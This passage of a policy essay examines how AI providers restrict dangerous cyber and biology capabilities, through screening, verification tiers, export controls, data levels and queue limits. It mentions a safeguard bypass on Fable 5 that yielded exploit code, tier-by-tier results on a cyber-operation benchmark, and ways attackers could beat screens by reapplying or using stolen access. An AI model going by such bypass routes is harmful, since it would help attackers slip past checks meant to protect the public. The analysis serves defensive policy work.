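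OpenAI has tried several arrangements in 2026. Its *Cyber Safety* describes the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it launched in February. When automated monitors flagged requests as possible cyber misuse, the system sent them to GPT-5.2, a less capable model. Affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity through Trusted Access. OpenAI warned that the system would sometimes reroute requests from people doing legitimate security work or unrelated work, and asked them to report mistakes.

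The restriction at first applied to whole accounts, so a developer could lose the better model for all work after a few suspicious requests. OpenAI recognised that Trusted Access wouldn't suit everyone and planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. This fits the evidence better, because a single odd request is evidence about that request but a weak reason to give its author a worse model for a week of unrelated work.

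OpenAI held back some GPT-5.6 answers for an additional automated check, as it later did with Astra. Users of the coding tool who didn't want to wait could retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and weaker model, and OpenAI promised not to switch them without telling them. Holding one answer is about the mildest restriction possible, and an attacker still gets nothing until the check finishes. This works only because the check is automatic and short. The July version of OpenAI's guidance, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, doesn't mention the retry option, so the company may have dropped it.

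Some restrictions still applied to the whole account. In June, if a user made many risky requests, the additional checks could run on every request, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. The checks stopped after a period without risky activity, but new risky activity extended that period. For a tester who makes such requests every day, the checks might therefore never have stopped.

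Companies that use the specialised cyber models through OpenAI's API, the interface for other companies' software, face harsher restrictions. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company may suspend access if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, and that a user who wants access back before a seven-day period ends has to contact support. An attacker is just as dangerous after seven days, so the suspension helps only if somebody uses that time to review the attacker's activity.

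OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an error rate for any of these restrictions. It expected the rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic", which could mean that the screen is accurate or just that few people ask about cybersecurity.

### Accounts that look under-age

OpenAI also predicts which ChatGPT users are under 18 and moves them to a version with more safeguards. Adults mistaken for minors can restore full access by proving their age through Persona, an outside identity service. eWeek's *ChatGPT’s New Age Detection System Includes ‘Selfie’ Verification* describes a selfie check, and Persona may also ask for an official ID in some cases.

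OpenAI restricts users first and confirms their age afterwards, based on a prediction it knows will sometimes be wrong. This is defensible because the restriction is mild and the confirmation is quick, although not everyone finds it mild. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many adults mind the extra click less than having to hand over more personal details because a chatbot misjudged their age. To limit how much personal data is kept and shared, Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

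A user can also verify her age before the system flags her, and OpenAI then stops predicting her age. One check is enough because an adult can't become a minor again. A security tester can apply early too, so she doesn't have to wait when she needs an exploit. But her employer and contracts can change, so her approval becomes less reliable over time.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how often its age prediction is wrong. Counting the adults who verified their age wouldn't show the error rate, since some adults will accept the teen version rather than send their passport to someone they don't know.

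### Gun sales and the three-day rule

When someone in the United States tries to buy a gun from a licensed dealer, the dealer contacts the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS), which searches for a criminal record or anything else that bars the buyer from owning a gun. The FBI then tells the dealer to proceed, deny the sale or wait. If the dealer still has no final answer after three business days, federal law permits the sale, which lawyers call a default proceed.

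ATF, the federal bureau that regulates gun dealers, gives an example in *Firearms sales or deliveries*. A dealer contacts the federal background check system (NICS) on a Thursday and receives no decision. If state offices close on weekends, the third business day is the following Tuesday, and the dealer may hand over the gun on Wednesday.

For buyers under 21, the wait can last up to ten business days, but only if NICS notifies the dealer within the first three that it has cause to investigate further. This rule runs until 30 September 2032. It gives investigators more time to check buyers whose juvenile records are hardest to check, without making every young buyer wait that long.

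Most gun buyers get an answer too quickly for the three-day rule to affect them. *Compliance Unveiled* (2026), a presentation by the gun industry's trade association, NSSF, reports recent figures that the FBI gave at an industry event in January 2026. Of every 100 buyers over 21, 71 get an answer within about 15 seconds and another 20 within half an hour. The remaining nine wait for further research. Overall, about 94.7% may eventually proceed, 1.1% are refused and 4.2% never get a final answer.

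Nearly half of the people whom NICS delays have checks that remain unresolved, usually because a record is missing, such as a court's report of the outcome of an arrest. The default therefore applies to almost four times as many people as a refusal does.

The number of dangerous buyers who get a gun before their check is finished is disputed. In 2017, NICS had not finished 310,232 checks after three business days, according to NRA-ILA (2019), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association. In 6,004 of these cases, the FBI later found that the buyer was barred and asked ATF to retrieve the gun. NRA-ILA points out that this is only 1.9% of the unfinished checks, and suggests that poor records or too few resources may be to blame.

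The percentage is probably too low, because it counts every check that never got an answer as a sale to a lawful buyer. If at least half of the unfinished checks in 2017 stayed unresolved, as the 2026 figures suggest, then at least 4% of the checks that were resolved involved barred buyers. But NRA-ILA is right that the large majority of delayed buyers are probably lawful, and that better records would help both them and the police.

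The 6,004 cases were also about 6% of that year's 103,985 refusals. The checks in those cases were accurate but finished too late to stop the sales. In 2015 Dylann Roof bought a pistol after the three days had passed and used it to murder nine people at a church in Charleston. The FBI later admitted that a full check would have barred him.

Taking a gun back after a sale is slow. The FBI asks the dealer whether he sold it and then refers the case to ATF, which has to find the buyer. *Promulgate a regulation requiring maintenance of all incomplete background check records* (2020), by Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, counts 261,312 checks in 2019 that NICS couldn't resolve in three business days and notes that it isn't clear how often such retrievals succeed. An AI provider can end a user's access in seconds, but it can't recover an exploit the model has already written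 or the patient records stolen with it.

A serious argument for the three-day rule is that, without a deadline, an agency could deny people a constitutional right by never answering them. Applicants for a higher tier have no constitutional right to an exploit, but they can also lose months to an unfinished review, and the delay does the provider little harm. A deadline would help them even if it didn't bring full access. For example, after ten days the provider could be required to pass the case to a senior reviewer or grant the next tier down.

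For weapons that Congress considered more dangerous, such as machine guns and silencers, American law requires the buyer to wait for ATF's approval, however long it takes. For ordinary guns, the dealer may still complete the sale if the check is unfinished after three business days. A bill to lengthen that wait has made no progress since James Clyburn introduced it in June 2025, according to Congress.wiki's *Enhanced Background Checks Act of 2025*.

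### When applications outnumber reviews

Suppose a provider receives 120 applications a day and its reviewers can decide 100. The backlog grows by 20 a day, so after 30 days 600 applicants are waiting. That is six days' work, and a person who applies on the thirtieth day waits six days even if her own review takes an hour. With a applications and c decisions a day, after t days

Backlog = (a − c) × t

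Wait for a new applicant = backlog / c

After 90 days the wait is 18 days. Hiring enough reviewers to decide 120 cases a day would only stop the queue from growing. To also clear the 600 cases already in the queue within a month, the provider would need to decide 140 a day.

The queue reaches three days' work on day 15. If this provider granted access by default after three days, every applicant from then on would get access before anyone had looked at the application. An attacker could cause this by sending in hundreds of worthless applications. Denying access until the check is finished is safer, because a long queue then delays legitimate users but lets nobody in unchecked.

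Queues also last much longer than the surges that cause them. Say a provider normally receives 100 applications a day and can decide 120. It launches a new model, and 2,000 people apply on the first day, leaving 1,880 waiting. Because reviewers can decide only 20 more applications a day than normally arrive, the queue takes about three months to clear, and providers launch models more often than that.

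The federal tax on most silencers and similar weapons fell from $200 to nothing on 1 January 2026, and the number of checks on these weapons doubled from about 3,000 a day to 6,000. Before the rush, ATF had been approving one common type of application in two to four days. NICS automatically gives a recommendation on 77% of its checks. This must have absorbed much of the increase, because automated checks can grow with demand in a way that human reviewers can't.

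Applicants who reapply make the queue longer. Anthropic lets people reapply seven days after a refusal, which is fair to someone who uploaded the wrong document. But if a provider got 100 new applicants a day, refused 30% of all applications, and everyone it refused kept reapplying with the same chance of success, it would eventually receive about 143 applications a day. A team that can decide 120 a day could handle the new applicants but would fall behind once repeat applications were added.

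Reviewers under pressure could decide 120 cases a day instead of 100 by spending a sixth less time on each. They would probably save that time on phone calls to references and other slow steps, which are also the hardest for a forger to beat.

A provider can do better by changing the order in which it reviews applications. It could review those from hospitals under attack first, and decide easy applications automatically so that reviewers have more time for doubtful ones. If it has let some people in before their checks finished, it should finish those checks first. A bill in Congress would apply this idea to guns. According to Congress Docket's summary, dealers would have to report a default sale within 24 hours, and NICS would have to prioritise that buyer's check.

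It also helps to tell people how long they will wait. Oregon State Police's *Firearms Instant Check System (FICS) Program Overview* describes a state law under which the police must give the dealer an estimate of the wait if they can't decide within 30 minutes. A penetration tester who has an estimate can use another tool or move her client's test to the following month.

### Conditions that last after approval

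Because an approval gets less reliable with time, providers attach conditions that continue for as long as the access does.

Several of these conditions limit what a thief could do with an approved account. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires users to log in with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and to replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use the account, so anyone who copies it can use the account too. A key stolen at a random point in its week works for another three and a half days on average, which is still long enough for a criminal who needs only one day. From 15 December 2026, the company will no longer allow long-lived keys for this tier and will require a login method that a fake website can't capture.

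OpenAI requires individual users to have a hardware security key, a small device that holds a login secret nobody can copy. It gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply. Users who turn off the required security settings can lose their approval. Turning the settings back on doesn't restore it, so they have to verify their identity again and reapply, and they may be refused.

A user who loses her login devices and starts to recover the account with a saved recovery code has to wait 48 hours. The wait is itself an interim restriction, because it also delays a thief who has found the code and gives the real owner two days to notice the attempt.

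Other conditions limit how many people hold the access. Anthropic allows 75 users for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access, and they must belong to the team named in the application. In its developer console, each administrator counts towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses the special access in all its workspaces until the number comes down. The limits are hard on a firm with 200 testers, but every additional account could be stolen or misused, and a small named team is easier to investigate if that happens.

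After approval, OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off until an administrator enables them, and in its coding app the user must also switch them on. A tester can therefore keep the ordinary safeguards for unrelated work, such as writing an invoice. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has listed in advance, which would stop a thief from using a copied key at any other address.

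Some of these conditions are easier to enforce than others. Anthropic's console won't activate a workspace if its key settings are wrong. But the company can't see from its own systems whether a testing firm has run background checks on its staff, so it asks the firm to attest that it has, and a dishonest firm can lie.

Monitoring addresses some of the risk that those promises leave. Anthropic generally requires verified customers to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default it wants people to be able to review what its automated systems flag. Amazon's cloud service doesn't support such reviews yet, so for now Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations with an exemption. Customers have good reasons to dislike letting Anthropic keep their data, since their conversations may describe unfixed flaws. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store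 the data in cloud systems they control.

If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. It sets no expiry date for approvals. By contrast, under the long-standing rule for gun checks, a check covers only one transaction and lapses after 30 days. Yearly renewal would identify testers who have left the profession, but it would also send every approved user back into the queue. A provider could reduce that load by asking only about what might have changed.

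Providers also withdraw access by mistake. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed Daybreak Blue from affected users, apologised and asked them to apply again under the current rules. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that his access had worked until the day before and that he now saw a message that he couldn't be verified or was ineligible. One complaint doesn't show how common this was, but it does show that legitimate users can't count on keeping a tier, and losing one can disrupt work they have promised to clients.

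### Testing the tiers

Anthropic tested how much its tiers change what a user can do. It used CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages. Claude Opus 5.5 tried each challenge five times under each set of safeguards, with the results that Help Net Security reported:

| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
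| No verification | 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

Without verification, the safeguards blocked every trial at the first prompt. Under Red Team Access, nothing blocked the model, but it still failed 16 trials because the operations were too hard for it.

The restrictions clearly work against someone who asks openly for this kind of help. They also make it reasonable to give a firm Defense Access while it waits for Red Team Access. If a criminal group is behind the application, the model it can use during the wait completes 8% of such operations instead of 68%. An honest testing firm faces the same reduction, so the length of the review matters a great deal to it.

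The 8% figure is rough. Five attempts at the same challenge are likely to turn out alike, so all four successes may have come from one challenge that the Defense safeguards don't detect. In that case, an attacker who wanted that kind of operation would succeed most of the time. The published summary also doesn't describe anyone trying to disguise the requests, as a real attacker would.

The test also cannot measure how often the safeguards block work that each tier is meant to allow. Anthropic warns that the safeguards will still refuse some permitted work by approved users, and measuring these refusals would require a second set of trials of ordinary malware analysis and incident response.

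The test doesn't show how often Anthropic's reviewers would approve criminals, because Anthropic set the safeguards for each tier and no one had to apply. To measure this, the company could hire people to apply with invented firms, forged test reports and friends posing as clients. It would need many such applications, because even if reviewers rejected all of 20 fake applicants, the true share who get in could still be as high as 14%.

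## Limits on where models and access can go

A user who passes every check can still give the capability to someone who hasn't passed any. The penetration tester could lend her login to a friend at another firm, or post her client's exploit on a forum. If she had a copy of the model, she could give that away too. Movement restrictions limit where a capability can go after someone receives it.

Four things can move: the model weights, the account or key, the output, and the data or computing power for building an equivalent model. They differ most in whether anyone can get them back.

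| What moves | Who can stop it | Can anyone recall it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | The developer, before release; a government, through export licences | No |
| Account or key | The provider or the customer's administrator | Yes, in seconds, once somebody notices |
| Output, such as an exploit | The provider, before the user sees it | No |
| Training data | Whoever holds it, before publication | No |
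| Computing power | The cloud provider or the chip exporter | Yes, but not a model already trained with it |

A provider that is unsure whether an answer is safe has more reason to withhold it in biology than in cybersecurity. A software exploit loses most of its value once the owners of vulnerable systems install a patch, but nobody can protect people against a more dangerous virus that quickly.

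### Weights

Because a developer can't take back weights that somebody has downloaded, confirmation has to come before release.

Good checks on recipients may not be enough if there are many of them. Suppose a developer gives the weights of a biology model to n vetted laboratories, and each has a probability p per year of letting a copy escape through theft, carelessness or a dishonest employee. If the leaks are independent, the probability of at least one within t years is

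1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If 200 laboratories each hold a copy of a model, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 63% after one year and over 99% after five. With 20 laboratories, it is 39% after five years. These numbers are invented, as are those for accounts below. One leak is enough to defeat the restriction, because the leaked copy can be copied again.

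A developer who is unsure about a model can host it first and release the weights later, but not the other way round.

Developers that never release their weights still have to stop thieves from copying them, and the large size of the files makes this easier. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the machines holding it can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to extract it, while users can still get about 2.5 million answers a day of a thousand tokens each. The limit doesn't stop an insider who can raise it or walk out with a disk, and it doesn't protect keys or exploits, which are small enough to send out quickly.

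### Export controls on weights

A government can restrict where model weights go by requiring a licence to send them abroad. The United States first did so in January 2025, in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The rule covered advanced chips and the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open one.

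The first exemption was hard to avoid, since a licence requirement can't stop foreigners from getting a file that anybody can download. The second followed from the same reasoning, but it let one company exempt its rivals' closed models by publishing a strong model. The rule also set security conditions for storing the weights of the most advanced American models abroad.

The control on model weights had little time to work. Companies had to comply from 15 May 2025, but Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the new administration told officials not to enforce the rule. (BIS is the Commerce Department's export control bureau.) A year later, GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had announced its repeal but not completed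 it.

Commerce finally rescinded the rule on 16 November 2026 and issued a new one on remote access to chips, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The control on model weights was part of the old rule, so it has presumably ended too. But Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did to Anthropic in June.

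### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included the company's own foreign employees, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

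The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

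Anthropic had a stake in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar view. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a bypass, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials knew of anything worse.

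Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two legal grounds Commerce cited. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

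Both grounds were open to challenge. Commerce treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. But BIS had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which Commerce would not need if it already had that power. The military intelligence regulation names particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

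Commerce lifted the limits in two steps. The first, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Gold (2026), in *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*, notes that Fable 5 remained blocked. Defenders could therefore use the model with fewer safeguards again while the public still couldn't use the safer version. This order makes some sense because Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations, while Fable 5 was for anyone.

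On 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the order as a step towards government approval of every frontier release.

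Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The classifier suited the problem much better than the order did, because a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards works equally well for criminals inside and outside the United States.

### Nationality and location as a screen

Location is easy to check. A provider sees the internet address of each request and usually the country of the customer's bank card, though a user can disguise the address with a service that costs a few dollars a month. Nationality is harder to check because somebody has to look at a document. Wybitul estimated that a commercial identity check would cost under $2 per user, but Anthropic described Fable 5 as available to hundreds of millions of people, so checking them all might cost hundreds of millions of dollars and could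 not be done within hours.

The more serious weakness is that nationality is a poor predictor of intent. The invented provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them malicious. If foreigners held 80% of the legitimate accounts and 90% of the malicious ones, barring them would stop 90 attackers and 799,920 legitimate users, or about 8,900 legitimate users per attacker. Barring people at random would be only slightly worse, at about 10,000 per attacker. The automated screen in the earlier example flagged 105 legitimate users per attacker.

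Blocking only a few countries can work better. If those countries account for 2% of legitimate users and 40% of attackers, the rule blocks about 500 legitimate users for each attacker it blocks. But these attackers are probably also the most experienced at hiding their location, and those who work for a government can pay someone outside the blocked countries to apply for them.

Restricting access by location can be reasonable even if location doesn't indicate intent, because checks on users work partly by deterrence, and signed promises and recorded names don't deter people the police can't reach. This supports stricter rules for people in countries that won't cooperate with an investigation. It doesn't support treating a Canadian in Toronto like a military hacker in Pyongyang, or treating a foreign engineer in San Francisco differently from an American colleague.

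The AI Diffusion Rule did distinguish between countries. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it gave 18 allies nearly free access to advanced chips, capped exports to most of the world and barred them to arms-embargoed countries. When BIS announced the end of the rule in May 2025, it said the tiers would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The June 2026 order gave all allies second-class status. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) said it would "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific.

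### Customers whom the provider can't see

A provider can check only the people it deals with. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the June order could affect people who had never logged in to Claude, because companies had built the models into internal tools and automated agents. An American firm might have broken the order by letting a foreign contractor use one of these tools.

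Resale weakens every other check in the same way. Suppose an approved security firm puts a chat window on its website and passes each message to Claude. Anthropic sees one verified customer, while the person typing could be a thief. The rules of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program therefore depend on how much control the firm's customers get:

| What the firm offers | What its customers can do | Anthropic's rule |
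| --- | --- | --- |
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Separate approval for each service |
| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Separate approval; Defense Access only, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Anything else, such as prompting the model | No applications accepted yet |

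An officer of the firm has to sign off on each offering, and a firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme. A firm that uses its tier only internally has to keep customer traffic in a separate workspace. Organisations on Claude's Team plan can't split access this way, so they can't serve customers until Anthropic approves the service.

A managed service gives the client the model's output but not access to the model. If a criminal hires the tester's firm and claims to own a clinic's server, he will learn from the finished report how to break in. Anthropic never deals with him, so the firm has to discover the lie. It is in a good position to do so because it meets its clients and reads their contracts.

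Many users get Claude through cloud companies or other platforms. An organisation that buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft has to link its cloud account to an organisation that Anthropic can verify, and prove that it controls the account. Users of third-party platforms built on Claude apply to Anthropic through a link that the platform supplies. They can get Defense Access or Red Team Access, but not Specialized Access. Users have to register a second time, but this means Anthropic doesn't have to rely on the platform's judgement of who its customers are.

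For the two higher tiers, workspaces in Anthropic's developer console must have API keys turned off. This is stricter than replacing keys every week because it leaves no keys for users to pass on.

Anthropic can end a reseller's access as quickly as anyone else's, but that also cuts off the reseller's honest customers. The decision gets harder as the reseller grows, so it makes sense to require approval before a service has thousands of users.

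### Checks on computing power

Someone who can't get access to a model might train their own. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, which they could rent from a cloud provider. The provider can see how many chips a customer rents, for how long and who pays, but usually not what the customer is training.

The amount of computing power a customer rents is therefore a convenient screen. Most customers rent far too little to train a frontier model, so the provider can reserve slower checks, such as finding out who ultimately owns the company, for the few who rent a lot.

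In rough outline, the November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre that rents large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. One threshold is 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, a measure of chip speed, which is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney advises companies to also check for indirect ownership, because a barred company could rent through a subsidiary elsewhere.

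The AI Diffusion Rule had covered cloud providers by presuming that certain rentals would lead to an unlicensed export of controlled weights, according to National Law Review, since a foreign customer could take the model it had trained abroad. The new rule instead attaches the licence to the chips, and Commerce's power over chips is much less doubtful than its power over access to a model.

A bill that two members of Congress introduced in June would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes one of them as saying that China shouldn't be able to rent what it can't buy. Reports to a central office could expose a customer who splits his work among several providers to stay below each one's threshold, but a voluntary scheme will miss him if one of those providers doesn't report.

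A cloud provider can stop a training run, but it can't recall a model that the customer has already downloaded. Checking large customers also doesn't help much once dangerous weights are public, because running a model or removing its safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train it. The attack on Llama 2, for example, cost $200. Specialised biological models can also need much less computing to train than a frontier model, so it may be easier to control their data than their computing.

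### Biosecurity Data Levels

Most biological data is harmless and widely shared, but some laboratory measurements show which changes make a virus spread faster or escape immunity. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Access |
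| --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Everything not covered below | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outdoors or evade tests | Verified identity and a hardware key |
| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease, escape immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the particular use |
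| BDL-4 | Which variants of potential pandemic viruses are worse than the natural ones | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

The case for controlling data depends on how much models need it. When the developers of ESM3, a protein model, removed viral proteins from its training data, the model did worse on viral tasks. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model was poor at predicting which changes help human viruses. But Evo 2's weights are public, and after some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on human viruses, it got better at predicting viral sequences it hadn't seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

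These experiments support the idea that data matters. They also suggest that leaving dangerous data out of an open model gives limited protection, because anyone who can find the data can train the model on it. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore restrict the data itself, but only data that scientists have not yet produced, since existing data, like published weights, cannot be recalled.

The proposal would keep data at the two highest levels in a trusted research environment. A researcher sends code to a secure computer instead of downloading the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. If she trains a model on highly hazardous data, its weights stay inside too. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers in England analyse health records in a similar way. Nobody has shown that this works for very large training runs, which would need secure clusters of AI chips.

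For data that does leave, the proposal includes hidden marks that help trace a leak, and decoys such as a protein that could never fold properly. An honest scientist would have little reason to use the decoy, so a request for it is grounds for suspicion. Both methods need work, because an attacker may be able to erase the marks and a badly designed decoy could end up in real research.

The levels also rest on an assumption that may prove false. Bloomfield and colleagues reserve the strictest controls for laboratory measurements because they expect that a model can't learn how a virus will behave from genetic sequences alone. Yet several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach becomes good enough, a developer could get much of the dangerous capability from data at the less protected levels, or from sequences that are already public.

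### The objection from open science

Scientists share data so that others can check their results and build on them, and restrictions slow this down. For example, committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary or aimed at unpopular research. Delays also hurt small laboratories more than large ones that have their own data. Restrictions may also exclude people who would have useful ideas but would never think to apply for access.

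Bloomfield and colleagues accept that open access should be the rule. They reply that nearly all biological data would stay at BDL-0, and that researchers should have a guaranteed deadline for decisions and a right to appeal. They would also lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, and have Congress fund a shared research environment so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

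They also argue that developers can release a model's weights with less worry if the data needed to make the model dangerous is hard to get. Closing a few datasets could therefore make it possible to keep many models open, which should appeal to supporters of openness.

This is a good answer to the complaint about checking results, because a second team can run its own code on the same protected data. It is less convincing about outbreaks, because vaccine researchers do much of their most useful work before anyone knows which virus will spread. Lifting a restriction in the first week of an epidemic doesn't make up for the years in which they couldn't easily compare data. How much this matters depends on how often legitimate researchers need data from the top levels, which nobody seems to have measured.

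Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. If one laboratory abroad publishes the same measurements, anyone can download them, including people who were denied access to an American research environment. American laboratories would still have to apply for access to their own version.

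## Repeated attempts, stolen access and substitute models

A screen may become much less effective as attackers adapt. In a hypothetical example, if a screen catches 80 of 100 attackers in its first month and half of those 80 then copy whatever worked for the other 20, it catches only 40 of the same 100 in the second month. The screen would still catch 80% of the first month's attacks, so the provider has to keep testing it with new ones to notice the decline.

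### Applying again

In the earlier example with two independent checks, a malicious applicant had a 6% chance of approval. If he can apply n times, and each attempt is independent of the others, his chance of at least one approval is

1 − (1 − 0.06)^n

For ten attempts, that is 46%. Of 20 malicious applicants, about nine would get in instead of one.

Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days and states no limit on attempts. If it meets its two-day target for reviewing Defense Access applications, ten attempts take 83 days. An attacker could make about 40 attempts in a year, which would raise his chance of being approved at least once to 92%.

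Real attempts are not independent, which can help or hurt the attacker. If 6 in 100 attackers have a convincing forgery and the other 94 don't, reapplying gets nobody else in. But a refused applicant may learn from the refusal. If his chance starts at 6% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, he has a 67% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts. Having the fake applicants suggested earlier reapply repeatedly could show which case is closer to the truth.

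A provider can limit repeated attempts by linking every application to one verified identity, so that someone who has been refused can't start again with a new email address. Anthropic has some of what this requires, since it asks for only one application per organisation and checks individuals against a physical government ID. The table shows how different limits on attempts affect the 10,000 applicants in the earlier example.

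| Applications allowed per identity | Malicious applicants admitted, of 20 | Legitimate applicants still refused, of 9,980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 | 973 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 95 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 9 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 0 |

Allowing a second application admits about 780 more legitimate people for each additional attacker. Allowing a third admits about 80 per additional attacker, and a fourth about 8. If a provider thinks that admitting one attacker does as much harm as wrongly refusing 100 people, it should allow only two applications.

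The table assumes that reviewers refuse legitimate people at random. Some failures are close to random. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that people can usually fix a failed ID check by taking the photo in better light or using another document. A blurred photo isn't a sign of bad intent, so it shouldn't count towards the limit. But a new testing firm without a client reference will fail for the same reason every time, and a strict limit could shut it out permanently. A reviewer who sees an earlier refusal may also trust it instead of reassessing the application, so a second review may not correct the first.

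People also have good reasons to change accounts. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who had been in the programme since April says they opened a new account because their work email didn't support the login security that OpenAI was about to require. They passed the identity check, but the new account still didn't get access. In another thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user says verification kept failing with the same government ID that had worked before, so they moved to Claude. The cause of these failures isn't clear, but a provider that links identities needs a reliable way to move an approval between accounts.

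### Unauthorised access to Mythos

Someone who uses an approved person's account avoids the confirmatory check. Something similar reportedly happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and restricted to a few dozen organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source.

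*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group combined that person's access with information leaked from Mercor, an AI training startup, to guess where Anthropic kept the model. The group used Mythos regularly, but not for cybersecurity, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (Arab News, 2026).

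Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. Anthropic did not confirm the details Bloomberg reported in this statement, and it doesn't appear to have published its findings.

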